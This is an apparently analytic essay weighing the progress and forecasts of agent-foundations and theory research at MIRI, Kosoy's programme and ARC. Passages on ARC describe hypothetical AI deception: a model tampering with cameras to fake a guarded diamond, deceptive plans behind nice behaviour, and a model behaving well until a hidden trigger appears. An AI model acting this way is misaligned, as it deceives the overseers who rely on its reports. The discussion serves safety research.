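Kosoy wrote the 2023 report partly to answer Nate Soares, who had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to an existing programme does little to speed it up. *A note about differential technological development*, another of his posts, distinguishes work that many people can do at once from work that has to be done in sequence, and argues that the second kind is the bottleneck. Kosoy replied that her agenda has plenty of well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel.

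The disagreement depends largely on how much of the work is sequential. If a fraction s of it is, and n equally good researchers share the rest perfectly, they need

s + (1 − s)/n

of the time that one researcher would take. Suppose s is 30%. Ten researchers would then finish in 37% of the time, and even a thousand would need slightly more than 30%. Kosoy could be right that she has room for many more people, and Soares could still be right that they would not bring the end much closer.

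The record supports Kosoy on the first point. Gabor and Cataltepe worked on separate problems, and both produced something she valued. Pathak helped answer a question from her 2023 list. Through SPAR, another mentorship programme, fourteen people and their mentor built an infra-Bayesian agent, though none of them had written the original theory. These results would be hard to explain if different researchers' work on this agenda could not add up at all.

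The main line of theorems looks more sequential. The 2020 theory made the bandit thesis possible, and the more general bounds of 2025 and the efficient algorithm of 2026 both build on that thesis. Kosoy is an author of all four. More researchers might have shortened the gaps between them, but nobody could have studied how fast the bandit algorithms run before someone had defined the problem. There is no sign yet of the acceleration she hoped for, though it would be hard to detect without a measure of progress.

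The later stages of Kosoy's plan will probably be harder to divide among researchers than the current one. She has put off most of the work on Physicalist Superimitation until the foundations are much further along. She also expects that if several of her research directions succeed, someone will have to merge them into a single theory.

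## MIRI's research plans and its reports of failure

MIRI has changed course more often than either Wentworth or Kosoy. From 2017 it ran two kinds of research at once, the published work that grew out of its 2014 agenda and a mostly secret project that relied on writing software. In 2020 its leaders announced that the secret project, the research they had been most excited about, had largely failed. At least one reader took this to mean that MIRI had given up on agent foundations, until a MIRI employee corrected them. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024.

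### The 2014 agenda and its yearly grades

In the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein start from the argument that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a superintelligent system would by default have a reason to acquire them. They list six problems:

- *Realistic world-models*: how an agent can learn about a world that contains it.
- *Decision theory*: how an agent should work out what would follow from each of its options.
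- *Logical uncertainty*: how to give probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted.
- *Vingean reflection*: how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself.
- *Error tolerance*: how to build a system that accepts correction if its designers have made a mistake.
- *Value specification*: how to give a system the right goals.

In 2015 Soares named five open problems, much like these, and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. A year later, in a Q&A for MIRI (2016), he credited one new result, logical induction, with serious progress on two of the five and perhaps a third. His 2015 statement gave no probability, so it was more of a hope than a forecast, but by his own standard it came true early.

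Outsiders were less sure, and a colleague of his listed their mixed reactions in the same session. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought logical induction was important, but reviewers for Open Philanthropy had not been impressed by the preliminary results that led to it, and no leading decision theorist had significantly endorsed MIRI's work on decision theory.

MIRI's yearly predictions on its five-point scale looked reasonably good at first. From 2015 to 2017, across five research areas, MIRI's grade for itself matched the prediction eight times, beat it four times and fell short three times. In 2018 it matched in two of the five areas and fell short in the other three, with an average prediction of 2.4 and an average grade of 1.6.

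MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) explains that more of its 2018 research was private than Garrabrant had expected when making his predictions. MIRI added that the grades covered only published work and weren't a good measure of its overall progress. It made no predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell how much it would publish that year. MIRI therefore stopped publishing its most gradable forecasts just as most of its research became private.

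### Logical induction

Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. It requires anyone who is certain of some axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them. If nobody has calculated a particular digit of π, a sensible person gives a 10% chance that it is 7, but the theory allows only 0% or 100%.

In their 2016 paper on logical induction, Garrabrant and four colleagues replaced this demand with a weaker one, which they described using a market. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for each of a growing list of mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays a dollar if the claim is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a theorem-prover works through all possible proofs and outputs what it has proved. The traders in this market are computer programs, and each must be efficient, meaning the time it takes to choose its trades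 grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, given what the theorem-prover has announced so far. The reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

Much of what people want from a good reasoner follows from this one condition. If the market prices a claim and its negation at 45 cents each, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and is certain to get a dollar back. A trader who could do this every day would see its profits grow forever without risk, so the two prices have to approach a total of one dollar.

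Market prices also have to reflect patterns. Suppose an efficient program can list true claims that take a very long time to prove, and the market keeps pricing them at 60 cents. A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, collect its dollar and buy a share in a later claim. It never has more than 60 cents at risk, and after 1,000 rounds it has made $400. To avoid exploitation, the market must eventually price such claims close to a dollar long before the proofs arrive. For digits of π that no efficient program can predict, the price of "this digit is 7" has to settle at 10 cents.

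Garrabrant and his colleagues also found an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it admits a few more traders from a list of all the efficient ones, gives each a limited budget and pools them into a single fund. It then looks for prices at which the fund can't make money. The case of a single claim shows why such prices exist. Let d(p) be the number of shares the fund would buy at price p, with a negative number for selling. The rules require d to be continuous, so a small change in price changes the order only slightly.

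- If d(0) ≤ 0, the algorithm sets the price at 0, where nobody can profit by selling.
- If d(1) ≥ 0, it sets the price at one dollar, where nobody can profit by buying.
- Otherwise d is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must be zero somewhere in between. The algorithm picks that price, and the fund doesn't trade.

With many claims at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem does the same job. The algorithm finds the prices only approximately, but it can keep the fund's profit on day n below 1/2ⁿ dollars. The fund's total profit then never exceeds

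1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the fund that includes it would make unlimited profits, and it can't.

The algorithm is far too slow to use. To enforce the traders' budgets, it has to consider every combination of truth values that the theorem-prover hasn't ruled out. A hundred unrelated claims have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. The algorithm also has to search for the prices by brute force.

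The criterion also only describes what happens in the long run, and a faster algorithm would not change that. If someone replaced the first billion days of prices with nonsense, the market would still meet the criterion. The regret bounds Kosoy looks for are more useful here because they limit how much an agent can lose by a given time. Logical induction also doesn't specify how an agent should act. An agent with good probabilities for mathematical claims still needs to know what would happen if it took the five-dollar bill, even though it is going to take the ten.

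None of this bothered Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*. He wrote that a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle, and now somebody had. He saw the theory as a hint about how real AI systems might reason, since they may also need to use probabilities in mathematics. By the standard of deconfusion this is a success, probably MIRI's clearest. But it wasn't a step towards a tool, and he didn't forecast when one might follow.

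### Results on the rest of the list

Functional decision theory, which Soares published with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017, treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function that may be running in several places. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has in effect run the same function as the agent. The agent therefore considers what would happen if the function's output were "take one box", and concludes that it would get the million dollars. But a function has only one output for a given input, and nobody has a satisfactory account of what would follow if it had a different one. The lack of such an account also causes the mistake with the five-dollar bill.

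Demski and Garrabrant call *Embedded Agency* an informal survey of obstacles, so it counts as a clearer statement of the problems rather than a solution to any of them.

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, from 2020, describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary around it. A frame is a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns and the resulting worlds as entries. Suppose the agent can take an umbrella or leave it, and the weather can be wet or fine. The agent can ensure that it stays dry, because it is dry in both columns of the umbrella row, but it can't ensure that it also has its hands free. There are many ways to divide the same world into rows and columns, and Garrabrant studied how the resulting agents relate to each other, including when one is part of another.

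In 2021 he followed this with finite factored sets, a theory of cause and time. Suppose a clerk copies a long list of digits, 70% of them ones and the rest zeros, and gets each digit wrong 10% of the time. Ones and zeros in the original are equally likely to be miscopied, but in the copy about 5% of the ones and 21% of the zeros are errors. The errors are therefore independent of the original but not of the copy, which under the theory implies that the original came first. The standard method for inferring causes from data can't establish this order if the two lists are its only variables. The theory covers finite worlds, and someone would have to adapt it before using it to look for agents inside a large neural network.

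The table compares the 2014 list with MIRI's own grades and the main published results, some of which came after the grades.

| Problem | MIRI's grades, 2015 / 2016 / 2017 | Main results | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | 5 / 5 / 2, graded with logical uncertainty | Cartesian frames, finite factored sets, infra-Bayesianism | A practical way to model a world that contains the agent |
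| Logical uncertainty | 5 / 5 / 2, as above | Logical induction | A usable algorithm |
| Decision theory | 3 / 3 / 3 | Functional decision theory | An account of choices the agent doesn't make |
| Vingean reflection | 3 / 4 / 4 | A 2018 result by Eisenstat for agents that use logical induction | A version for agents that someone could build |
| Error tolerance | 1 / 1 / 2 | Clearer statements of the problem | A solution |
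| Value specification | 1 / 2 / 1 | Clearer statements of the problem | A solution |

MIRI made the most progress on the most purely mathematical problems. It graded its progress lowest on the two problems most directly concerned with alignment, how to make a system accept correction and how to give it the right goals. This may be the right order to work in, since a theory of goals probably needs a theory of agents first. Even so, the early high grades were a poor guide to how close MIRI was to a usable result.

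The published strand never had a schedule against which its progress could be checked. One reason is that researchers can't estimate how long each piece of a problem will take before they know what the pieces are. In the discussion under *Embedded Agents*, the opening part of the web version of *Embedded Agency*, one researcher was asked for the other major pieces of the problem and answered, "That is what I am trying to figure out."

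### The secret project, 2017 to 2020

MIRI (2017) announced that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing its agent foundations agenda. The following year, Soares described them only in outline. The most ambitious was to find a replacement for gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train neural networks. MIRI hoped the replacement would be as widely applicable but produce systems that people could understand and align. The researchers also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software.

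Soares believed that good engineers could speed this work up, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI therefore aimed to hire ten new research staff by the end of 2019. Its budget was $2.1 million in 2017, and it spent slightly over $7.4 million in 2020. Some of the increase paid for moving staff during the pandemic, and MIRI didn't say how much it spent on each strand of research.

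MIRI also decided to keep most of its new results private by default. Soares worried that ideas for aligning AI might help people build more powerful AI, and he reported that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to consider this risk first. He also thought explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders would take time. He acknowledged that donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their support.

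He gave no date or numerical probability. He thought it "very possible" that MIRI could resolve enough confusion before AGI arrived, a claim that is hard to grade. But he also wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", which was close to a real forecast and proved wrong about two years later.

MIRI's interim reports gave little warning that the project would fail. In May 2019 MIRI described progress on the new directions as "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, though significantly slower than it would have liked. In December 2019 it still reported steady progress but was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

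He said he meant non-public research on new foundations for AI. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) likewise ties the setback to the research described in the 2018 post. In the same strategy update, MIRI listed Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of the year and did not suggest that either had failed.

The failure is still relevant to agent foundations. In 2018 Soares said that the new work attacked the same sort of problem from different angles, and that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. Both lines of research relied on the assumption that a small group could become much less confused about alignment before AGI arrived. The secret project's failure is some evidence against that assumption, though not against any of the theorems.

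MIRI gave up partly because Soares thought the work was going too slowly, given how far off AGI seemed and how hard alignment looked. In the 2016 question-and-answer session, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MIRI researcher who co-wrote the logical induction paper, was asked what would make him give up on MIRI. One of his answers was a combination of slow research, short estimates of the time until game-changing AI, and little prospect of steering other AI researchers towards the problem. Because he named something like this reason four years before MIRI stopped, it is easier to believe that MIRI didn't invent it afterwards.

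### What the admission is worth as evidence

An organisation that depends on donations has good reasons not to announce that its main project has failed, so people should probably believe such an announcement. But the announcement did MIRI fairly little immediate harm. It held no fundraiser that winter, but it had already received more than $6 million in 2020.

The admission is much less informative about why the project failed. Soares was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. If MIRI managed the project badly, another group could do better. If the subject is too hard, everyone should expect to take longer, while a flaw in the theory would matter only to researchers who share that theory. Because MIRI didn't publish the work, nobody outside MIRI can tell which explanation is right.

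This limits how far the failure should change anyone's mind about the difficulty of the problem. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that the problem was or wasn't too hard to solve in time. They also thought an ambitious project like this one would fail 95% of the time if it was too hard, and 70% of the time otherwise, since most such projects fail anyway. After learning of the failure, their probability that the problem is too hard should rise from 50% to

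0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 58%.

MIRI's earlier progress reports may be more useful evidence than its admission of failure. Its staff could see all of the secret work, had no obvious wish to deceive and eventually announced the bad news. Yet their reports went from "in line with our high expectations" to "largely failed" in only 19 months. A theorist's report of steady progress on work that nobody else can see is therefore weak evidence that the work will succeed.

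Some groups that never announce a failure may have quietly dropped projects that were doing as badly as MIRI's, so MIRI's reports of failure don't show that its research was worse than theirs.

### Did MIRI ask the right questions?

In *The Plan*, Wentworth argued that MIRI's progress was slow because its researchers had mostly been asking how to design an AI with certain guarantees, and had treated understanding agents in general as secondary. As an example, he pointed to their work on agents that choose by searching for proofs, which is not where anyone would start if they wanted to know how a bacterium makes decisions.

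His other example was tiling agents, which build copies or successors of themselves. Wentworth thought this looked like a simple model of evolution. Once researchers understood exact copying, they could add small mutations and check the theory against real organisms. MIRI had instead set the problem up as one proof system proving things about the next, which suits little besides an AI that rewrites its own code.

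Garrabrant disagreed in the comments. He divided MIRI's work into three eras, led by Yudkowsky until 2013, Fallenstein from 2014 to 2016 and himself from 2017. The people changed almost completely between eras, but he thought all three groups had aimed at roughly the same thing as Wentworth, because agency in general is a natural topic to arrive at. He took MIRI's use of proof-based agents as evidence, since they look so unlike real agents that anyone interested in a particular kind of agent would have rejected them. MIRI's researchers used them because they could prove more about them than about other models.

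Wentworth agreed that a general theory had always been in the background, but he didn't accept that it had been the main goal. He granted that logical induction sounded like part of such a theory. However, he didn't think it would reveal much about a bacterium, and he saw it as another sign of MIRI's preoccupation with reflection, an agent's reasoning about itself. He expected reflection to become much easier once researchers understood simpler agents. Garrabrant suspected that reflection was more central to the subject.

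They did agree on how much the history should count. Garrabrant proposed that Wentworth should treat MIRI's lack of progress as at least as informative as if MIRI had worked on exactly his problem for half as long. He also thought this was not a large adjustment, since over the previous decade MIRI had averaged only about four agent foundations researchers whose work was public enough to judge. Wentworth replied that this all sounded right. By that reckoning, MIRI's decade was worth at least

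4 × 10 × ½ = 20 researcher-years

of work on Wentworth's own question. That is less than many university departments do in a year, so MIRI's record doesn't show that the problem is hopeless. It is still more than Wentworth had put in himself when he forecast a paradigm in five years.

Wentworth also cited his own experience as evidence that the work goes quickly for someone who aims directly at a general theory. That was a reasonable argument in 2021, but his core theory has since fallen behind his schedule. If MIRI's main problem had been asking the wrong questions, asking better ones should have helped more than it has so far. Garrabrant's view that they were working on the same hard problem has held up somewhat better.

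### Policy before research

After 2020, MIRI spent two years looking for better plans while supporting both of its older lines of research on a smaller scale. In January 2024 it published a strategy update by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, that put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

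Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about policy, because politicians and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than it had predicted. He wrote that alignment research had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI".

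The update reports a poll of most MIRI researchers in the autumn of 2023, in which the median estimate for the arrival of AGI was nine years, or around 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years. One person's estimate was 52 years. Bourgon thought it very unlikely that the field would make progress quickly enough, but the update gives no estimate of how long the research would take or how likely it was to succeed.

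One staff member dissented in the update, arguing that MIRI's greater advantage in the longer term was in research. They suggested that MIRI use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that regulators could apply.

Bourgon had also written that MIRI would continue its alignment research and expand the research team. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that MIRI was still supporting various technical programmes. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such work yielding significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but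 had decided against both.

Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By then he had been out of a job for just over a month and had not yet found funding. The process leading to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

MIRI praised the team's work as "stellar" and gave timing, not failed research, as its reason. Its leaders had come to expect an earlier arrival date A, which lowers P(R < A), the chance of success in time. Money doesn't seem to have been the main problem either. MIRI (2024) reported in December that it had just over two years of reserves, more than it usually had going into a fundraiser.

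A commenter under MIRI's June 2024 newsletter found the decision surprising. A pause in AI development is valuable because people can use the extra time, so an institute campaigning for one should want someone working on the problems that a pause would leave time to solve. If MIRI's campaign succeeded, A would move later and the research would have a better chance.

Soares and Yudkowsky had a partial answer, since they believed that people should find ways to make themselves smarter before attempting to align such systems. The commenter had anticipated this, arguing that smarter people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to build on. The objection seems sound, particularly as Demski's search for funding suggests that nobody was ready to take the team on.

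### MIRI in 2025 and 2026

By the time of its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI was mainly known for its policy work and for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In the fundraiser discussion, a reader asked which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded, which had failed and how it could tell. An employee, speaking personally, considered the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. They also said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. They may have meant the secret project, although MIRI had announced in December 2020 that its main effort on that project was ending.

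The agent foundations work has clearly influenced how other researchers, including Wentworth, think. But MIRI originally aimed to clear up enough confusion for people to think clearly about safety before AI became dangerous, and its leaders no longer expected the work to do that in time.

The employee also wrote that MIRI's staff are "actually pretty calibrated" when they estimate a project's chance of working out. If so, their private estimates would be some of the best evidence about how often this kind of research succeeds. The employee gave no figures, and MIRI has not published the estimates.

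## ARC's theory programme and its changing reports

Unlike MIRI, ARC is still working on theory. Its ultimate goal hasn't changed since 2021, but its researchers have replaced their immediate target several times, and they have their clearest results on a target they set only in 2025. They have published few forecasts, so outsiders have to judge them mostly by whether they reached each target before moving on.

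### From hidden beliefs to heuristic arguments

ARC's first technical report, from December 2021, introduced the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which is how to train an AI to report what it believes rather than what it predicts a person would think. In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through cameras. If they reward the AI whenever the cameras show the diamond, they also reward it for tampering with the cameras. ARC wanted a way to find out what the AI knew about the diamond itself.

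*Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, describes ARC's aim as an alignment strategy that companies could adopt today and that would keep working on future systems. On its website, ARC gave no date for stopping. It said it would continue with such problems until it became more pessimistic about solving them or had grown enough to branch out.

In 2022 Christiano and two colleagues published a paper on *heuristic arguments*, around the time Wentworth thought ARC was converging on his own problem. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument gives only a best guess, usually by assuming that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. The standard example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. Around a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If the primality of n and n + 2 were unrelated, about one number in (ln N)² would begin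 a twin pair, or roughly 6,250 pairs below a million. The actual count is 8,169. The estimate is too low because n and n + 2 are related. If n is odd then so is n + 2, and there are similar connections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on. Allowing for these multiplies the estimate by 1.32, which brings it within about 1% of the actual count.

ARC hoped to explain neural networks in the same way, by starting with a crude guess and adding structure until the guess was accurate. The ARC post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, apparently from the end of 2022, divides the work into three steps. Researchers would formalise heuristic arguments, find specific enough explanations for a model's important behaviours, and check whether an instance of a behaviour happened because of a particular explanation. The post forecasts "significant progress over the next six months" on the first and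 third steps, and describes the second as the most likely to fail.

This is the only short-deadline forecast from those years in ARC's main public accounts. It has no probability or definition of significant progress, but later accounts suggest it did not come true. By 2025 ARC had deprioritized the general formal language for heuristic arguments, and in 2026 one of its researchers wrote that nobody had turned the hope behind the third step into a well-defined conjecture. The warning about the second step has held up better, since Christiano still thinks finding explanations is probably the main bottleneck.

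In October 2024 Jacob Hilton of ARC published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, which includes a diagram where an arrow from one problem to another means that solving the first should help solve the second. In the diagram, work on heuristic explanations should help with ELK and with keeping a model aligned in unfamiliar situations. ARC had two main uses in mind for these explanations. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* would detect when a good-looking result, such as a picture of a safe diamond, had an unusual cause. *Low probability estimation* would measure how often a model does something too rare to turn up in tests.

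In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), an early experiment on the second use, Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method on small language models. The kind closer to ARC's ideas, which extrapolates from the network's internal activity, did worse than the kind that searches for inputs that produce the rare output.

### From watching training to estimating a catastrophe

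*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which Michael Winer had published by June 2026, describes a plan with much that was in neither Hilton's overview nor the critique that followed it. As ARC's Winer describes it, the researchers would:

1. Watch a model's training and detect each new piece of structure as it forms.
2. Convert that structure into advice for a *mechanistic estimator*, an algorithm that works out how the model behaves by analysing its weights.
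3. Give the estimator a description of the inputs the model will meet, and estimate a quantity that matters for safety, such as the probability that the model causes a catastrophe.
4. Train the model further to reduce that estimate.

ARC wants to watch a network's training because the finished network might be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could efficiently learn anything from its code except what it does. An adversary might scramble a network's weights in the same way, but a record of the training would still show how the network's structure arose.

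A simple case shows why structure helps with rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating the three chances separately takes about three million samples. Waiting to see the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

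ARC has made most of its progress on the estimators. Winer admits that ARC's ideas about turning structure into advice are half-baked and that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. One idea is to describe a network by a short program that could have produced it. For AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, the program could contain the rules of some board games and the learning algorithm. But such a program would take as long to run as the original training, so the advice might also need longer programs that run faster.

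ARC had spent very little time on inputs from the real world or on what goal to train a model towards. Winer considers the training goal the most neglected part, and expects that ARC won't be able to test methods for it "for years". ARC had also mostly put off work on anomaly detection, which was supposed to catch the tampering in the diamond example.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a standard for its estimators, which it calls the matching sampling principle (MSP). *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) starts from the usual way to estimate a network's average output, which is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. With 1/ε² samples, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. If ε is 0.1, this takes 100 runs and the expected squared error is 1% of the variance.

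The principle is that analysis can always do at least as well. Let M_θ be a network with parameters θ, which takes a context c and a random input x. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π not much longer than θ itself, such that for any ε:

- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Averaged over random contexts, G is at least as accurate as sampling: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
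- G is mechanistic.

The principle includes a context because π could simply state the answer if there were only one average to estimate. A short explanation can't list the answers for every possible context. A second version of the principle requires that someone can find π during training, in about the time the training takes. The alignment plan needs this version because nobody can use an explanation they can't find.

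ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a function has 2²⁰ possible inputs, about a million, and a crude argument suggests that it outputs 0 on average. If 100 inputs are tried and all give 1, a sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would keep the estimate of 0 for the unchecked inputs and give 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, unless the explanation π provides a reason for the pattern. This estimate can be very wrong when the explanation is incomplete. ARC accepts that because it doesn't want to trust a model merely because it behaves well when observed.

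### A small network worked both ways

A network with two inputs and three neurons is enough to compare the methods. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each neuron replaces negative numbers with zero:

a = max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂), b = max(0, 4x₁ − 3x₂), output = max(0, a − b).

To calculate the average output from the weights, start with the first layer. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ is normal with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, and so is 4x₁ − 3x₂. The two sums are independent because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. Cutting off the negative half of such a distribution leaves a variance of

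25 × (1/2 − 1/(2π)) ≈ 8.52,

so a − b has mean 0, variance 17.04 and standard deviation 4.13. The next step is a heuristic assumption, that a − b is also normally distributed. The average output would then be 4.13/√(2π) ≈ 1.65.

The true average is 5/(2√π) ≈ 1.41, so the calculation is off by 0.24. The calculation takes slightly more arithmetic than one run of the network, so the comparison allows the sampler two runs. The output has a standard deviation of 2.56, so the average of two runs has a typical error of 2.56/√2 ≈ 1.8. The sampler would need about 117 runs to match the calculation's accuracy.

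The calculation is imperfect because a − b isn't normally distributed. ARC's method, *cumulant propagation*, improves on it by tracking more facts about each layer. The first two cumulants describe means, variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from normal. Including the fourth cumulant here changes the answer to about 1.56, and a sampler would need about 276 runs to match that. In wide networks each neuron adds up many inputs, so its total is usually much closer to normal and the corrections are smaller.

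### Results on random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied this method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are plain layered networks. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a demanding enough level of accuracy, their best algorithm needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling, where n is the network's width. The proof covers neurons that apply polynomials, and they tested other kinds by experiment.

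At a width of 256 and with the same amount of compute, their best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They conjecture that the error, relative to the variance, is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and K is the highest order of cumulant they track. If so, doubling the depth multiplies the bound by 16 when K is 4, though a wider network could offset the increase.

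The results on rare events are closer to what ARC needs for safety. With enough compute for 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once an event is rarer than one in 5,695. ARC's method had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that. It did better than every alternative ARC tried until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695, or about one in 57 million. This result is much better than the one on language models, but the networks were much simpler.

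The method also did less well when the researchers used it for training. When they trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, ordinary training on samples was slightly more efficient. They suggest this may be because their guarantees apply only to random networks, and the smaller network stops being random as it learns. They measured compute in arithmetic operations, but in practice some minor operations took up most of the running time.

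ARC has since launched a public contest to improve these estimators, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". One entrant reported in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) that on networks with 16 layers, a blend of three parts calculation to one part sampling beat either method alone. The sampled part can't help with catastrophes too rare to sample, so a better score in the contest isn't always progress towards ARC's purpose.

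### Matolcsi's objections and the replies

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its agenda. He explained why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), the first of three posts, which ARC recommended to its readers. In 2026 someone who had just returned to ARC, presumably Christiano, replied point by point.

His biggest worry was *empirical regularities*. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of a fact about the world, and nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation of the model's behaviour therefore has to take some facts as given. But if "Obama follows Barack" can be taken as given, "the model behaves nicely when asked" might be too, and then the explanation would miss any deception behind the nice behaviour.

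In its 2026 reply, ARC says more clearly that it intends to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, and to accept facts without explanation only if they are about data from the outside world. It used to think it might have to accept rules of thumb, such as a queen being worth nine pawns. Now it expects to predict mechanistically how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing games. It prefers simple facts about the data, such as "Obama follows Barack", which takes up a tiny part of a model. "This model always behaves nicely" is not simple in this sense, because it is about as complicated as the model.

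That is a real answer in principle, but nobody has tested it on a trained language model. ARC plans to return to the question once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. In 2025, another ARC researcher had conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment could avoid empirical regularities.

Matolcsi also worried that the search for explanations could pursue the wrong ones. A model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. A search rewarded for deeper explanations could waste time rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the model's deceptive plans. ARC replies that it no longer picks which behaviours to explain. It wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that captures all the structure the network gained in training. Unimportant details would add to the estimator's running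 time rather than to the explanation. ARC must still choose which facts about the data to model, but this choice is narrower than the earlier one.

A third objection concerned behaviour that depends on other agents. People can explain why a shop has food by saying that its staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. "The AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" is a similar explanation, but it fits an AI that honestly guards the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras equally well. The reply concedes that if an AI builds another AI, ARC's method gives no guarantee about the second one.

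ARC's estimates could also miss an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular huge number that nobody can yet factorise. Almost any distribution of test inputs gives those factors a negligible probability, so the estimated danger would be negligible too. ARC acknowledges the problem and wants to search over distributions that nobody could actually sample from. Another difficulty is that if a company builds on a model it has already trained, ARC has missed the chance to watch the structure form. Matolcsi thought ARC might have to ask such a company to restart training from scratch.

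He said he would change his mind if a single method explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, a result that would leave him "extremely impressed and surprised". The 2026 results don't meet that test, because they are about random networks, which haven't learned any task.

### Odds with few dates

Matolcsi reported that ARC's staff usually gave the ambitious plans a 10-20% chance of succeeding. He gave roughly 0% himself, partly for a reason that isn't evidence about the research: with so much at stake, any higher figure would have obliged him to go on working there.

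When Christiano returned to ARC as executive director, he gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals "before broadly superhuman AI obsoletes our labor" (*Returning to ARC*, 2026). This is a chance of success in time, P(R < A), and he gave no estimate of either date. He thought existing alignment methods were 20-30% likely to break down before broadly superhuman AI, and he sees ARC as a backup in case they do. With other benefits included, he expected the next few years of ARC's work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

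He wrote that the plan depends mainly on two bets. The first, that all computational phenomena have good explanations, he considered very likely to be right. The second is that finding an explanation for what a network does is not much harder than training the network, and he put it at less than even. These statements leave room for very different views of the schedule. Suppose the first bet has a 95% chance. If the second has a 45% chance, his 10% implies that ARC would finish the rest in time in only

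0.10 / (0.95 × 0.45) ≈ 23%

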